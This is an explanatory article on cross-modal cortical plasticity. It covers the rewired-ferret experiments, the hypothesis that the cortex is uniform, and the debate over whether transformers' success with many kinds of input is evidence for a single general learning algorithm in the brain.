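# Cross-modal cortical plasticity as an analogy for modality-agnostic neural networks

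## Rewired cortex and networks that take any input

Cross-modal plasticity occurs when a brain area begins to process input from a sense it does not normally serve. The standard example comes from experiments on ferrets, in which cortex that would have served hearing came to respond to light. Some researchers see a parallel in artificial neural networks that learn from text, images and sound with few parts specialized for any of them. They argue that if one artificial design can learn from almost any kind of data, the cortex may also use one general learning method, and seeing may differ from hearing mainly because the cortex receives different signals. Some also hold that this general learner gets its goals from other, innate circuits in the brain.

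A modality is a kind of input, such as vision, hearing, touch or text. A modality-agnostic network handles different modalities without parts built for each. People use the phrase for several achievements that vary widely in difficulty.

### The cortex and the uniformity hypothesis

The cerebral cortex is the outer layer of the brain, a folded sheet of nerve cells a few millimetres thick. Perception, planning and language all depend on it. Most of the sheet has six layers of cells, but some evolutionarily older parts, such as the hippocampus, have about three. Anatomists divide the cortex into areas, which in humans include the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head and the primary auditory cortex (A1) at the side. Signals from the eyes and ears reach these areas through separate parts of the thalamus, an egg-shaped structure deep in each half of the brain.

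Cortical areas do very different jobs but look broadly alike under a microscope. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that a small circuit, repeated across the cortex, carries out the same basic operation everywhere, and that an area becomes visual, auditory or motor through its connections with the rest of the nervous system. In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), who reject the idea, describe it as a common view and credit it to Mountcastle among others. The proposal does not specify the operation, and they add that forty years of work have produced no agreement on what it is.

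Supporters of cortical uniformity now hold that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same learning method, with local variations. One learning method will produce different results from different input, so the hypothesis is consistent with an adult's visual cortex and language areas computing different things. It also allows for physical differences between areas, which vary in the number and thickness of their layers, the shape of their cells, and their long-distance wiring. Supporters compare these differences to the settings of a program, such as how fast it learns or how many units it has, and they expect that anyone who fully understood one area would be well on the way to understanding the rest. Critics reply that some of the differences amount to different computations.

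The hypothesis covers only the cortex, not the brainstem or the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, temperature and much else. It also does not imply that an adult cortical area can switch functions on demand.

### The ferret experiments

Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how much the input to a patch of cortex determines what it becomes. In a normal ferret, fibres from the retina run to the visual part of the thalamus and to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. Signals from the ear travel through the brainstem to the auditory part of the thalamus, which passes them on to A1. In one-day-old ferrets, the researchers removed the superior colliculus and disconnected the auditory thalamus from the fibres that would have carried signals from the ear, but did not operate on the cortex. Retinal fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus,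 which kept its normal connection to A1, so signals from the eye reached A1 along the route that normally carries sound.

The design depended on the animals' age. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, point out that at this stage the fibres from the thalamus have not yet entered the developing cortex, and the long sideways connections within it have not begun to grow. Earlier studies had mostly deprived older animals of sight, after much of the visual circuitry was in place. Those studies could show that cortex needs activity to maintain its circuits, but they gave little evidence about whether the pattern of that activity helps to build them.

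When the ferrets had grown up, the group recorded from their brains. The cochlea, the sensory organ of the inner ear, sorts sound by frequency along a line, and A1 normally holds a one-dimensional map of those frequencies. Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1990), in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that the rewired A1 instead held a two-dimensional map of the retina, which is a surface. In 1992, Roe and colleagues reported that single cells in the rewired area responded most strongly to edges at a particular angle or movement in a particular direction, as cells in V1 do.

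In V1, cells that respond most to the same angle are grouped in patches, and at certain points patches for all the angles meet like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues looked for the same arrangement in rewired A1. They showed moving stripes at four or eight orientations to the animals and photographed the exposed cortex, which reflects slightly less light where it is active. Patches and pinwheels appeared in all four rewired ferrets they imaged. A1 in two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes. The researchers then used electrodes to compare 42 cells in rewired A1 with 48 in normal V1. The two groups were equally selective for orientation and fired at nearly the same average rate, about 14 impulses a second.

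The wiring within the cortex had changed too. The group injected a dye-like marker at one spot, and it travelled back to the cells that send connections there. In normal A1, those cells form a band that follows the map of sound frequency. In rewired A1, they lay in separate patches spread at right angles to that band, as in V1. These connections tended to link places that responded best to the same orientation.

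| Measurement by Sharma and colleagues | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of orientation tuning | reference level | same as V1 | no visual response |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | no visual response |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regularity of the connections | highest | intermediate | lowest |

Individual cells matched those of normal visual cortex, but their arrangement was less orderly. Pinwheels were a quarter as dense, and the patches for each angle were larger and repeated less regularly across the surface. Sur told MIT News (2000), in *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn to 'see'*, that the rewired area had "less graceful organization" than V1, and that the environment does not write on a blank slate. Some of this disorder could reflect a poorer signal rather than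 the tissue itself. Most of the retinal fibres that reach rewired A1 come from W cells, which generally carry coarser signals, while V1 draws mainly on X and Y cells.

These results did not show that a ferret could use what its auditory cortex now received. Many physiologists had supposed that each sensory area produces a fixed kind of sensation, so activity in auditory cortex would be experienced as sound whatever caused it. Pallas's laboratory at Georgia State University illustrates the idea with the flashes of light people see when they press gently on a closed eyelid. Pallas began a behavioural test of the idea in Sur's laboratory, and Laurie von Melchner completed it.

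For this test the group rewired one side of the brain and left the other to develop with normal sight. The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë describe the logic in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*. The ferrets first learned to give one response to a light and another to a sound, with stimuli that went to the normal hemisphere. The experimenters then presented lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served. If the auditory cortex still signalled sound, the ferrets should have given the response for sound, but they gave the response for light.

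Lesions then showed that the ferrets were using the rewired A1 to detect the lights. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), a sceptical review of the field, reports that the ferrets still detected the lights after the experimenters destroyed the visual thalamus that feeds V1. When the experimenters also destroyed the rewired A1, the ferrets' detection of light collapsed but their detection of sound did not. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones through the rewired pathway, though with lower acuity than in normal vision.

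The ferrets classed the stimuli as lights, but Hurley and Noë caution that this leaves some doubt about whether the animals had a visual experience. Researchers also dispute how far the results apply to cortex in general, because V1 and A1 are both primary sensory areas and may have been similar before the rewiring.

In people born blind, the visual cortex responds during hearing and touch, including Braille reading, without any surgery. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that it also responds during language and arithmetic. In *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* (2025), spoken words produced more activity in the visual areas of 20 people born blind than in those of 20 sighted people. Makin and Krakauer suspect that the loss of sight mostly amplifies weak signals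 that everyone's visual cortex receives from other senses. Xiao and colleagues doubt that amplification can explain responses that grow as calculations get harder or sentences get more complex.

### Neural networks and four meanings of "modality-agnostic"

The ferret study became an argument for a research programme in machine learning. In the early 2010s, much work on images, speech and text still relied on features that specialists designed by hand, with a different set for each. Andrew Ng complained in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides from those years, that such features took time and expert knowledge to produce. As an alternative, he presented the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, citing the 1992 ferret study and an experiment by Metin and Frost that routed visual input into the part of the cortex that serves touch. If the cortex could manage with one learning method, engineers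 might hope to find one too.

The kind of program Ng had in mind, a neural network, is in essence a long formula with adjustable numbers in it. It consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed curve. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its output is

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

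where f is the curve and b is one more adjustable number. The architecture is the plan of the network, which settles how many units it has, how they connect and which curve they use. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they usually start at random values.

Training requires a loss function, a formula that scores the network's errors. For a network that predicts the next word of a text, the usual score is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. A confident correct prediction, with p = 0.9, costs about 0.1. If the network gave the right word only one chance in ten, the cost is about 2.3. The training program works out how the loss L would change if each weight w rose a little, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

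w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over a great many examples. Engineers do not write in rules of grammar or descriptions of edges. The network acquires them, so far as it does, as settings of its weights.

Architecture still affects what a network learns, because it gives the network an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. A convolutional network, for years the usual design for images, applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. This predisposes it, even before training, to pick up local patterns wherever they occur.

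The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has fewer built-in assumptions about any one modality. It processes a sequence of tokens, which are units of input such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a slice of sound. For each token, the network calculates weights that sum to one across the tokens it can draw on, then mixes in their information in those proportions. This calculation is the same whatever the tokens represent. A separate component called an encoder, which engineers may train on its own, often converts pixels or sound waves into tokens.

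When someone calls a network modality-agnostic, the claim may be any of these four:

- Same architecture: engineers train one design separately on each modality. The resulting networks share a plan, but each has its own weights.
- Shared weights: one set of weights learns from all the modalities, so that text, images and sound all have to make use of the same numbers.
- Moved weights: engineers train a network on one modality, such as text, and then apply the weights to another, such as images, with little or no further change.
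- Unprepared input: the network takes in raw data, with no step that prepares one modality differently from another.

These grades are not cumulative. A network can use the same weights for text and images and still depend on an image-only encoder. Even a network that takes raw data may need to be trained anew for each modality.

The ferret experiments come closest to the same-architecture grade. Ferrets are deaf for their first weeks of life, so the rewired A1 began receiving signals from the eye before it could have learned anything from sound, and no earlier learning had to carry over. The retina and thalamus had also processed those signals before they reached A1.

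### Learning from scratch, and where goals might come from

A system learns from scratch if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. Its architecture and learning rules can still be innate. A convolutional network that starts with random weights qualifies, even though it has built-in assumptions about images, because its initial outputs are useless.

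Plasticity means only that something in the brain changes lastingly under certain conditions, and circuits that worked well from the first day can also be plastic. The ferrets demonstrate plasticity in A1, but the recordings from grown animals cannot show whether A1 had useful circuitry before any input arrived.

Learning from scratch is also compatible with instinct. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has built a model of the brain around the concept, imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song from birth but has no instructions for singing one. Another part of its brain could start with noise and improve by trial and error until the song passed the brainstem's test. The song would be typical of the species and in that sense innate, but the bird would still have learned from scratch how to sing it.

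Byrnes divides the whole brain along these lines. His learning subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch, mainly the cortex, the striatum (a large structure beneath the cortex involved in choosing actions) and the cerebellum at the back of the brain. He estimates that these parts make up more than 90% of the human brain. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus, the brainstem and related circuits. It holds innate reactions and sends rewards and teaching signals to the learning subsystem. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. This division is a hypothesis, and neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on it.

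Arguments from the ferret experiments and from transformers tend to mix up three independent questions: whether the cortex is uniform, whether it learns from scratch, and whether its goals come from outside it. The cortex could use thousands of different learning methods in thousands of places and still learn from scratch, as Byrnes notes. It could also use a single method but start life with useful connections that evolution had set differently in each area. And a system that learned everything from scratch might need no outside source of goals if its design included an objective, such as predicting its next input.

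## The argument from transformers to a general learner in the brain

Researchers were reasoning from artificial networks to the cortex several years before transformers existed. The "one learning algorithm" hypothesis appealed to Andrew Ng because it would spare engineers from building thousands of separate modules for language, speech and other tasks. In a Wired profile quoted in The Dish's *Algorithm Intelligence* (2013), he said that in the early days of artificial intelligence, most people in the field thought human intelligence came from thousands of simple agents working together, which Marvin Minsky of MIT called "The Society of Mind". Engineers who believed this expected to have to build all those modules. Ng called deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, "our best shot at progress towards real AI".

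### The 2011 simulations

Ng's group at Stanford had already tested whether one algorithm could imitate several senses. Earlier modellers had reproduced recordings from the visual cortex and the auditory nerve, but generally with a different algorithm for each. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011), Saxe, Bhand and colleagues tried each of five existing algorithms on vision, hearing and touch, aiming to reproduce neurons' receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of input that raises or lowers its firing, such as a bright bar at a certain place and angle.

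Every model had three stages. The first imitated the receptors, which are light-sensitive cells in the eye, hair cells in the cochlea and pressure sensors in the skin of the hand. The second removed correlations between the input values, as a crude stand-in for all the processing between the receptors and the cortex. The third replaced the cortex with a learning algorithm that had to find recurring patterns in the data without labels or rewards.

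All five algorithms look for a sparse representation, which describes each input with only a few patterns from a large stock. One of them, sparse coding, takes a patch of an image as a list of numbers x and looks for patterns φ₁ to φₖ and amounts a₁ to aₖ such that

x ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₖφₖ,

with most of the amounts at zero. A common way to find them is to make this quantity as small as possible over many patches:

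‖x − Σ aⱼφⱼ‖² + λ Σ |aⱼ|.

The first term measures how badly the mixture reproduces the patch. The second penalizes the use of patterns, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Ng's example, a patch is represented as 0.8 of one pattern, 0.3 of another and 0.5 of a third, out of 64 available patterns. When the patches come from photographs of natural scenes, the patterns become edges at various angles, much like the stimuli that cells in V1 prefer.

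For vision, Saxe and colleagues cut patches from ten greyscale photographs of outdoor scenes. For hearing, they mixed natural sounds with recorded speech and split the result into frequency bands, roughly as the cochlea does. For touch, they collected their own data by having volunteers in blue latex gloves pick up objects dusted with white powder, which showed where the hand had made contact. The volunteers used the same grips as macaques, in the same proportions. The group recorded 1,248 grasps, each of which took about four minutes.

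They then compared what the algorithms had learned with published recordings from animals.

| Sense | Recordings | Main matches | Main mismatches or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | V1 of macaques | Length, proportions and sharpness of tuning | Fineness of the preferred stripes; too little variety of shape; no round "blob" fields |
| Hearing | A1, mostly of cats | Wider frequency range at higher frequencies; mix of preferences for rising and falling tones | Models favoured slow changes over time, while the animals' cells favoured a middle range of speeds |
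| Touch | Area 3b of macaques, which responds to light contact with the skin | Fields confined to one finger and larger on the palm; balance of excitation and inhibition | No timing data, so no test of responses over time |

A harder test drew on other laboratories' earlier experiments with animals that had received unusual input. From their third week, kittens had worn goggles that let through little except stripes at one angle, and they grew up with far too many V1 cells tuned to that angle. To imitate the goggles, Saxe and colleagues broke each photograph down into stripes of every angle and width, kept only those at one angle, and blurred the result slightly. They mixed these pictures with normal ones because the kittens had also had some normal sight. Rats raised with a pulsing tone had developed too many A1 cells tuned to its frequency, so the group added a pulsing tone to its sound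 recordings. Surgeons had joined the middle and ring fingers of adult owl monkeys, and within months many cells responded to both fingers, so the group fused the same two fingers of its gloves and recorded another 782 grasps.

In all three cases, all five algorithms changed in the same direction as the animals. After training on the fused gloves, some of the learned fields had two separate spots, one on each fingertip, as did the fields of some cells in the monkeys. But many of the learned fields that spanned both fingers had a gap along the seam, which the monkeys' fields lacked. The group attributes the gap to the glove, whose seam sat too deep to pick up much powder.

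These matches needed a good deal of tuning. The group trained about 60,000 models and reported the best-fitting settings for each algorithm and sense. When they applied the settings that best fitted one sense to the other two, the fits became slightly worse, but the successes and failures stayed the same. The comparison covered only primary sensory areas and only the simplest part of a neuron's behaviour, the part that a weighted sum of inputs can describe.

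Some of the success came from the search for sparseness. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most without trying to be sparse, usually learned fields that spread across several fingers. None of the five sparse algorithms did decisively better than the rest. Saxe and colleagues point out that areas with different mechanisms could therefore develop very similar receptive fields, provided that each favours sparse representations. Their results are weaker evidence for cortical uniformity than they first appear, because the comparison would have looked much the same if V1 used one of the five algorithms and A1 another. The group concluded only that a similar learning process could "in principle" operate throughout the primary sensory areas.

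The altered-input tests also bear on whether the cortex learns during life. A match with normal adult neurons doesn't show whether evolution or experience shaped them, since both could adapt an animal to the same natural scenes. The goggles, however, must have had their effect within the kittens' lifetimes. Like the ferret results, this shows that the cortex is plastic, but not that it learns from scratch.

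### From universal learning to transformers

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) drew a much stronger conclusion from work of this kind. He argued against evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as a collection of programs that evolution built for particular tasks, like recognizing faces or watching for predators. Cannell proposed instead that "all significant mental algorithms are learned", except for the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple innate circuits.

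In his definition, a newborn universal learning machine has three components: starting assumptions about which models of the world are likely, an initial measure of what counts as good, and a general method of learning. Almost everything else comes from experience. His hypothesis goes further than cortical uniformity because it covers the whole brain. In it, the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, route information between areas of cortex, and an innate reward system sets the first goals. The hypothesis also includes a version of learning from scratch.

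Cannell took his direct evidence from brains, citing the rewired ferrets, blind people who learned to process images through a device on the tongue, and blind people whose visual cortex processes the echoes of their own clicks. He described the success of deep learning as "additional indirect support". By 2015, engineers had used simple general methods on fast hardware to set records in recognizing images and speech, and to train a program that played Atari video games. Cannell argued that the training data determine what such methods learn to do: "Train it on speech data and it becomes a speech recognizer." When a reader objected that artificial networks were a poor guide to the brain, he replied that they were evidence in the form of "this is how it could work".

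That modest reply fits the evidence better than another passage in the same essay, in which Cannell noted that many different learning algorithms can reproduce features of the cortex if they train on suitable sensory data. He called this "a computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis", but if many algorithms produce the same features, those features cannot prove that the cortex uses only one.

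Transformers strengthened the analogy because one design could handle many kinds of data. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that engineers can train a transformer on sound, video or text and it learns the patterns in each. He said this "almost indicates" that the transformer is "some piece of cortical tissue", and he cited the rewiring experiments as a sign of how adaptable the cortex is. In an academic version of the argument, Ohmae and Ohmae (2025), two researchers at the Chinese Institute for Brain Research, suggest that general-purpose transformers may help to explain how the cortex and the cerebellum, each with a fairly uniform circuit, support such varied abilities. In their account, both structures predict future events from past input and learn from the errors.

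Karpathy does not think animals learn everything from scratch. Earlier in the same interview, he said he is very careful with analogies to animals, because evolution produced animals and nobody trains a network that way. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, and he suspects that much apparent learning in animals is the brain maturing. One can therefore compare the transformer to cortex and still believe that evolution supplies much of what an animal knows.

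### Byrnes's argument from uniformity

Steven Byrnes, who last revised his case in January 2026, uses transformers in a more limited way. He starts from cortical uniformity and argues for learning from scratch. His reasoning has these steps:

1. Different parts of the adult cortex do very different things, including vision, hearing, movement, language and planning.
2. All these parts run more or less the same method.
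3. One method that learns from scratch can come to do very different things if it receives different data and different teaching signals. Transformers illustrate this, since engineers have trained them to produce text, images, music and commands for robots.
4. Without learning from scratch, it is hard to see how the first two statements could both be true.
5. The cortex therefore probably learns from scratch.

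Transformers appear only in the third step, which they support well. The same-architecture grade of modality-agnosticism is enough for that step. Transformers do not give the second step comparable support, because training one network on music is not evidence about whether V1 and the language areas work alike. Byrnes rests that step mainly on anatomy, and he treats the visible differences between areas as different settings of one method. A reader who rejects cortical uniformity can therefore accept everything he writes about transformers and still reject the conclusion.

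The fourth step is also open to doubt, as transformers help to show. Suppose engineers train one transformer on text and another of the same design on images, then copy the finished weights into two new machines. Both machines run the same method and could go on learning by the same rule, but each does a different job well as soon as it starts running, without having learned it from scratch. The same would be true of a uniform cortex that started life with useful connections.

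Defenders of learning from scratch can reply that the genome is too small to store finished weights. Patel put this point to Karpathy, who agreed that DNA does not store the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, while Cannell puts the number of connections between neurons at about 100 trillion. Even if the whole genome were used to encode these connections, it would have one bit for roughly every 17,000 of them.

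This rules out a genetic list of every connection, but a short rule can set up a great many connections at once, for example by making cells in one layer prefer partners that respond to nearby points on the retina. Such rules could give an area a useful start without specifying each weight. The fourth step therefore needs evidence about what the young cortex can do before it has learned, which studying transformers cannot provide.

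### From a possible design to the brain's design

A working machine shows that a design is possible, but not that the brain uses it. The clearest attempt to connect the two is Alex Zhu's *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020). Before he learned about deep learning, Zhu thought that the cortex most likely contained many specialized mechanisms. He supposed that recognizing images, forming sentences and judging a position in the board game Go might be entirely different processes, each complicated. He was then surprised that engineers could match or beat people in image classification, speech synthesis and Go by training networks with one general method. Go surprised him most, because a good judgment of a position condenses a lot of strategy and can change completely if one stone is in a different place.

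Zhu argued that deep learning shows that general learning algorithms exist, and that this makes it more likely that the cortex runs one. He did not conclude that the cortex works like an artificial network. He also described a rival explanation of the rewiring experiments. Cortical areas might develop like stem cells, which start out alike and turn into different tissues according to the signals around them. An area that receives visual signals would follow one genetic program, and an area that receives sound would follow another. Rewired auditory cortex would then come to process light because visual input had switched on an innate visual program.

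Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much the success of transformers should change anyone's mind. Let G be the hypothesis that the cortex runs one general learning method and D the hypothesis that it runs many specialized ones. Let E be the fact that one artificial design works well with text, images and sound. Then

odds of G after E = odds of G before E × P(E given G) / P(E given D).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable E is under each hypothesis. Suppose someone starts out 40% confident in G (odds of 2 to 3) and thinks that transformers had a 75% chance of succeeding if the cortex is general. The 75% is below 100% because engineers might have failed to find a general method even if the cortex had one. All the numbers here are illustrative.

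| Chance of E if the cortex is diverse | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a general cortical learner after E |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 67% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 70% | 1.07 | 42% |
| 75% | 1 | 40% |

The success of transformers is substantial evidence for a general learner in the brain if the person would have expected transformers to fail given a diverse cortex, but almost no evidence if they would have expected success anyway.

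Which row of the table fits someone depends on why they believed in a diverse cortex. Zhu believed in it because no single method seemed able to handle such different tasks. Transformers refute that reason, so he belongs near the top. An anatomist might instead believe in diversity because cortical areas contain different cells and circuits. That anatomist belongs near the bottom, because those differences never implied that engineers with enormous amounts of data and computing power would fail to build a general learner.

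Engineers tested transformers without examining the cortex, so the success of transformers is evidence about the brain only because it shows that simple general methods can handle many kinds of data. Once someone is sure of that, further successes add nothing. For the person in the first row, belief in G cannot rise above 67%, however many modalities engineers add.

Given that general learning methods exist, the remaining question is whether evolution would have produced one. Cannell says that innate circuits give an animal a large advantage if it will certainly need them, but that extra genetic instructions are a disadvantage and simple designs evolve much more easily than complicated ones. He thinks these pressures favour general learning overall but admits that they are hard to quantify.

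The history of the transformer makes a close match with the brain less likely. Neuroscience inspired several parts of modern networks, including the convolutional network, which borrowed from the visual cortex. For speech and language, engineers had expected progress to come from recurrent networks, brain-inspired designs that feed their own activity back into themselves as they process a sequence. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* reports that the field changed direction after the transformer appeared in 2017, and that much of AI's recent progress has diverged from neuroscience. This divergence can also help the case for G a little. If engineers reached a general learner without copying the brain, such learners may be fairly easy to find, and evolution may have found one too. We still wouldn't know what method the cortex uses.

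The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2014 critique of cortical uniformity with Gary Marcus, now leaves open whether the cortex has a universal learning algorithm. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Patel that it is "a huge question and we don't know". He takes seriously the possibility that every cortical area learns to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model normally learns to predict the next token from earlier ones. He can imagine a cortex that resembles a large network trained on several modalities, but he does not know whether the cortex's connections with the thalamus do anything like what a transformer does.

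### Predictions made before transformers

People who believed in a general cortical learner can point out that they expected something like this. Ng was promoting the idea by 2013, and in 2015 Cannell wrote that data would determine what a general learner became. Zhu reports that before deep learning took off, Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had suggested that an early kind of many-layered network might reproduce the function of the cortex. Some advocates of cortical diversity were much more sceptical about deep learning. Marcus called it a "wild oversimplification" of a cortex with hundreds of different areas.

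A correct prediction shows what someone expected before the result could influence them, but it does not change the likelihood ratio. After transformers succeeded, an advocate of diversity could easily say that a diverse cortex had never implied otherwise. The engineers in Ng's story expected to need thousands of modules, which shows that people who thought intelligence was modular had drawn conclusions about how to build it. This is a reason to move up from the bottom row of the table.

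Several things reduce the credit the successful forecasters deserve. Cannell already had results from vision, speech and video games when he wrote, so he was partly explaining what had happened. He cited the Neural Turing Machine and Memory Networks as examples of simple universal learners. In both designs, a recurrent network learns to control a separate memory. Ng devoted much of his slides to sparse coding and related methods. Both were right about how general the successful methods would be, but neither described the transformer.

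People also remember evidence from AI selectively. One reader of Cannell's essay complained that whatever technique is fashionable in AI, someone claims that the brain works that way, until the fashion changes. Cannell himself wrote that through the 1990s and into the 2000s, evidence from AI and computational models had largely supported innate modules, because neural networks worked on small problems but did not scale up. By 2015, engineers had faster computers and better training methods, which they could have developed whether or not the cortex was uniform.

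Most importantly, these forecasts were about engineering. Someone with no opinion about the cortex could have predicted that one artificial network design would handle text, images and sound, and would have earned the same credit. Successful predictions about brains would count for more. The 2011 simulations come closer because they concerned real neurons, but here too the animal recordings came first, and the group tuned its models to fit them.

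## The argument that cortical areas run different computations

The case against cortical uniformity starts from the different tasks that cortical areas perform. Recognizing a face and keeping a phone number in mind seem to need different computations. Marcus and colleagues propose that the cortex consists of distinct building blocks, each of which performs an elementary operation that the brain can reuse in many tasks. They compare these operations to the basic instructions of a microprocessor.

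Cortical areas that run different computations could still look alike under a microscope. Marcus and colleagues suggest that every area might start from the same template of cell shapes and layers, and that local rules might then finish the wiring differently in each. In one area, cells of a certain shape might carry a chemical tag and connect only to partners with a matching tag. In another, cells of the same shape might strengthen their connections to whichever neighbours fire along with them. Evolution often produces variety by copying a working part and letting the copies diverge, so it would be unsurprising if cortical areas ran different computations.

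### Ten candidate computations

Marcus and colleagues list ten computations, with possible circuits and locations for each, and call the list preliminary.

- Rapid recognition, in the visual system. Some cells detect small features such as edges. Others respond if any of a group of those cells does, so that a feature counts wherever it lies.
- Working memory, in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Cells excite one another in loops, so their activity continues after the signal that started it has gone.
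- Variable binding, in the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. The brain ties a role, such as the subject of a sentence, to whatever fills it.

Variable binding is the hardest of these for a simple pattern recognizer. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same words, so a brain that registered only which words were present could not tell them apart. Binding also has to work for any word, including one the listener has just learned.

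Marcus and colleagues describe several ways in which neurons might do this. In one, activity at one place in the prefrontal cortex works as an address for a second place. The basal ganglia then open the second place for storage or reading, whatever it contains. In another, the brain represents every role and every word as a long list of numbers and stores the sentence as

subject ⊗ dog + object ⊗ cat,

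where ⊗ is a kind of multiplication that mixes two lists into a third. Swapping the animals gives a different total, and the same wiring works for both sentences. Nobody knows whether the brain has the precise connections that this scheme requires.

Marcus and colleagues assign two of their ten proposed computations to many cortical areas. These are routing information and gain control, which keeps a cell's response in a useful range. They argue that areas differ in part of what they compute, which is harder to refute than a claim that areas have nothing in common.

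### Caveats about the ferrets

Marcus and colleagues list reasons for caution about the rewired ferrets, the best-known evidence for uniformity. Researchers had demonstrated the effect only in primary sensory areas, which may share a pattern-recognition design that the frontal cortex lacks. The rewired auditory cortex also kept some of its original properties and gave the animals imperfect vision.

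They also point out that the retinal fibres found their new target through the mechanisms that normally guide growing fibres, which rely partly on molecular cues that the visual and auditory pathways share. Those cues might not work if an experimenter tried to reroute visual fibres to the prefrontal cortex.

Marcus and colleagues knew of no published case of vision being rerouted to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex, and they took this as indirect evidence against the idea that cortical areas are interchangeable. This evidence is weak, partly because of their own point about guidance cues. If fibres from the eye never reached the prefrontal cortex, the experiment would have failed without testing what that area can learn. In 2023 Makin and Krakauer still described the outcome of such an experiment as an open question.

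### Physical differences between areas

Marcus and colleagues also collected direct measurements of how areas differ. Some are of interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbours and which anatomists sort by the proteins they contain. Others are of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on a neuron that receive most of its excitatory connections.

| Feature | Primary sensory areas | Frontal or motor areas |
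|---|---|---|
| Commonest interneurons | In V1, about 75% contain the protein parvalbumin | In prefrontal cortex, about 45% contain calretinin, which makes them the largest group |
| Spines on each pyramidal cell | V1 is the baseline | Up to 23 times as many in prefrontal cortex |
| Main local connections | From layer 4 up to layers 2 and 3, and from layer 5 to layer 2 | In motor cortex, from layer 2 down to layer 5 |
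| Excitatory loops between neighbours | Less common | More common in frontal cortex |
| Response of excitatory synapses to rapid repeated signals | Most weaken | Some in frontal cortex strengthen |

Gene activity also varies across the cortex. Nearby areas tend to have more similar gene activity than distant ones, and one review cited by Marcus and colleagues lists 65 genes especially active in particular regions. In the mouse cortex, several genes are much more active in V1, A1 and the primary touch area than elsewhere. This supports the suspicion that the ferret experiments swapped inputs between two unusually similar areas.

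Large physical differences need not mean different computations, however. In the touch cortex of rodents, each whisker has its own column of cells. Some columns have up to 2.5 times as many neurons as others, yet they all appear to do the same job for different whiskers.

Newer atlases of brain cells confirm that cortical areas differ, but they make the differences look more like adjustments to a common plan. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* (Palmer, Song and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.7 million cell nuclei from nine areas in six donors and sorted the cells into 24 classes. Each class had the same marker genes throughout the cortex, and the proportions of the classes varied only slightly between areas, although V1 stood out.

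The larger differences were in the molecular makeup of cells of the same class. A receptor, the protein that detects a chemical signal from another neuron, consists of several subunits. Some subunits were more common in areas that combine many kinds of information, while others for the same receptor were more common in areas that serve the senses and movement. One of these subunits, GluN2B, slows the receptor's response, which affects how synapses strengthen. The activity of genes that control calcium inside the cell, which is also important for plasticity, varied from the front of the brain to the back.

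These findings could support either side. Faster or slower receptors seem like different settings of one computation, but enough such changes could also make a circuit run a different one. Palmer and colleagues leave open whether the differences come from the inputs each area receives or from its early development.

An experiment on mice separates these causes to some extent. In *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024) measured 104 genes in about 4.2 million cortical neurons. None of their fine-grained types of excitatory neuron belonged to a single area, and a typical type appeared in six to twelve of the 37 areas. But the mixture of types differed enough between areas that a program could use the mixture alone to assign small blocks of tissue to the right area 69% of the time, compared with 8% on shuffled data.

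The group then removed both eyes from four mice one day after birth and examined their brains four weeks later. They found no new cell types. The mix of cell types in the visual areas had become more like that of neighbouring areas, and 16 types were more or less common in V1 than normal, but V1 was still easy to tell apart from the rest of the cortex. *Tissueformer*, a later analysis of the same brains, used a program to redraw the map of areas from the cells and found that V1 shrank from 9.0 to 7.1 square millimetres.

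Chen and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment that used genetic methods to remove the fibres from the thalamus to the cortex, which erased the distinction between primary and secondary visual areas. They conclude that V1 needs this physical connection to acquire its identity, which signals from the eyes then refine but do not create.

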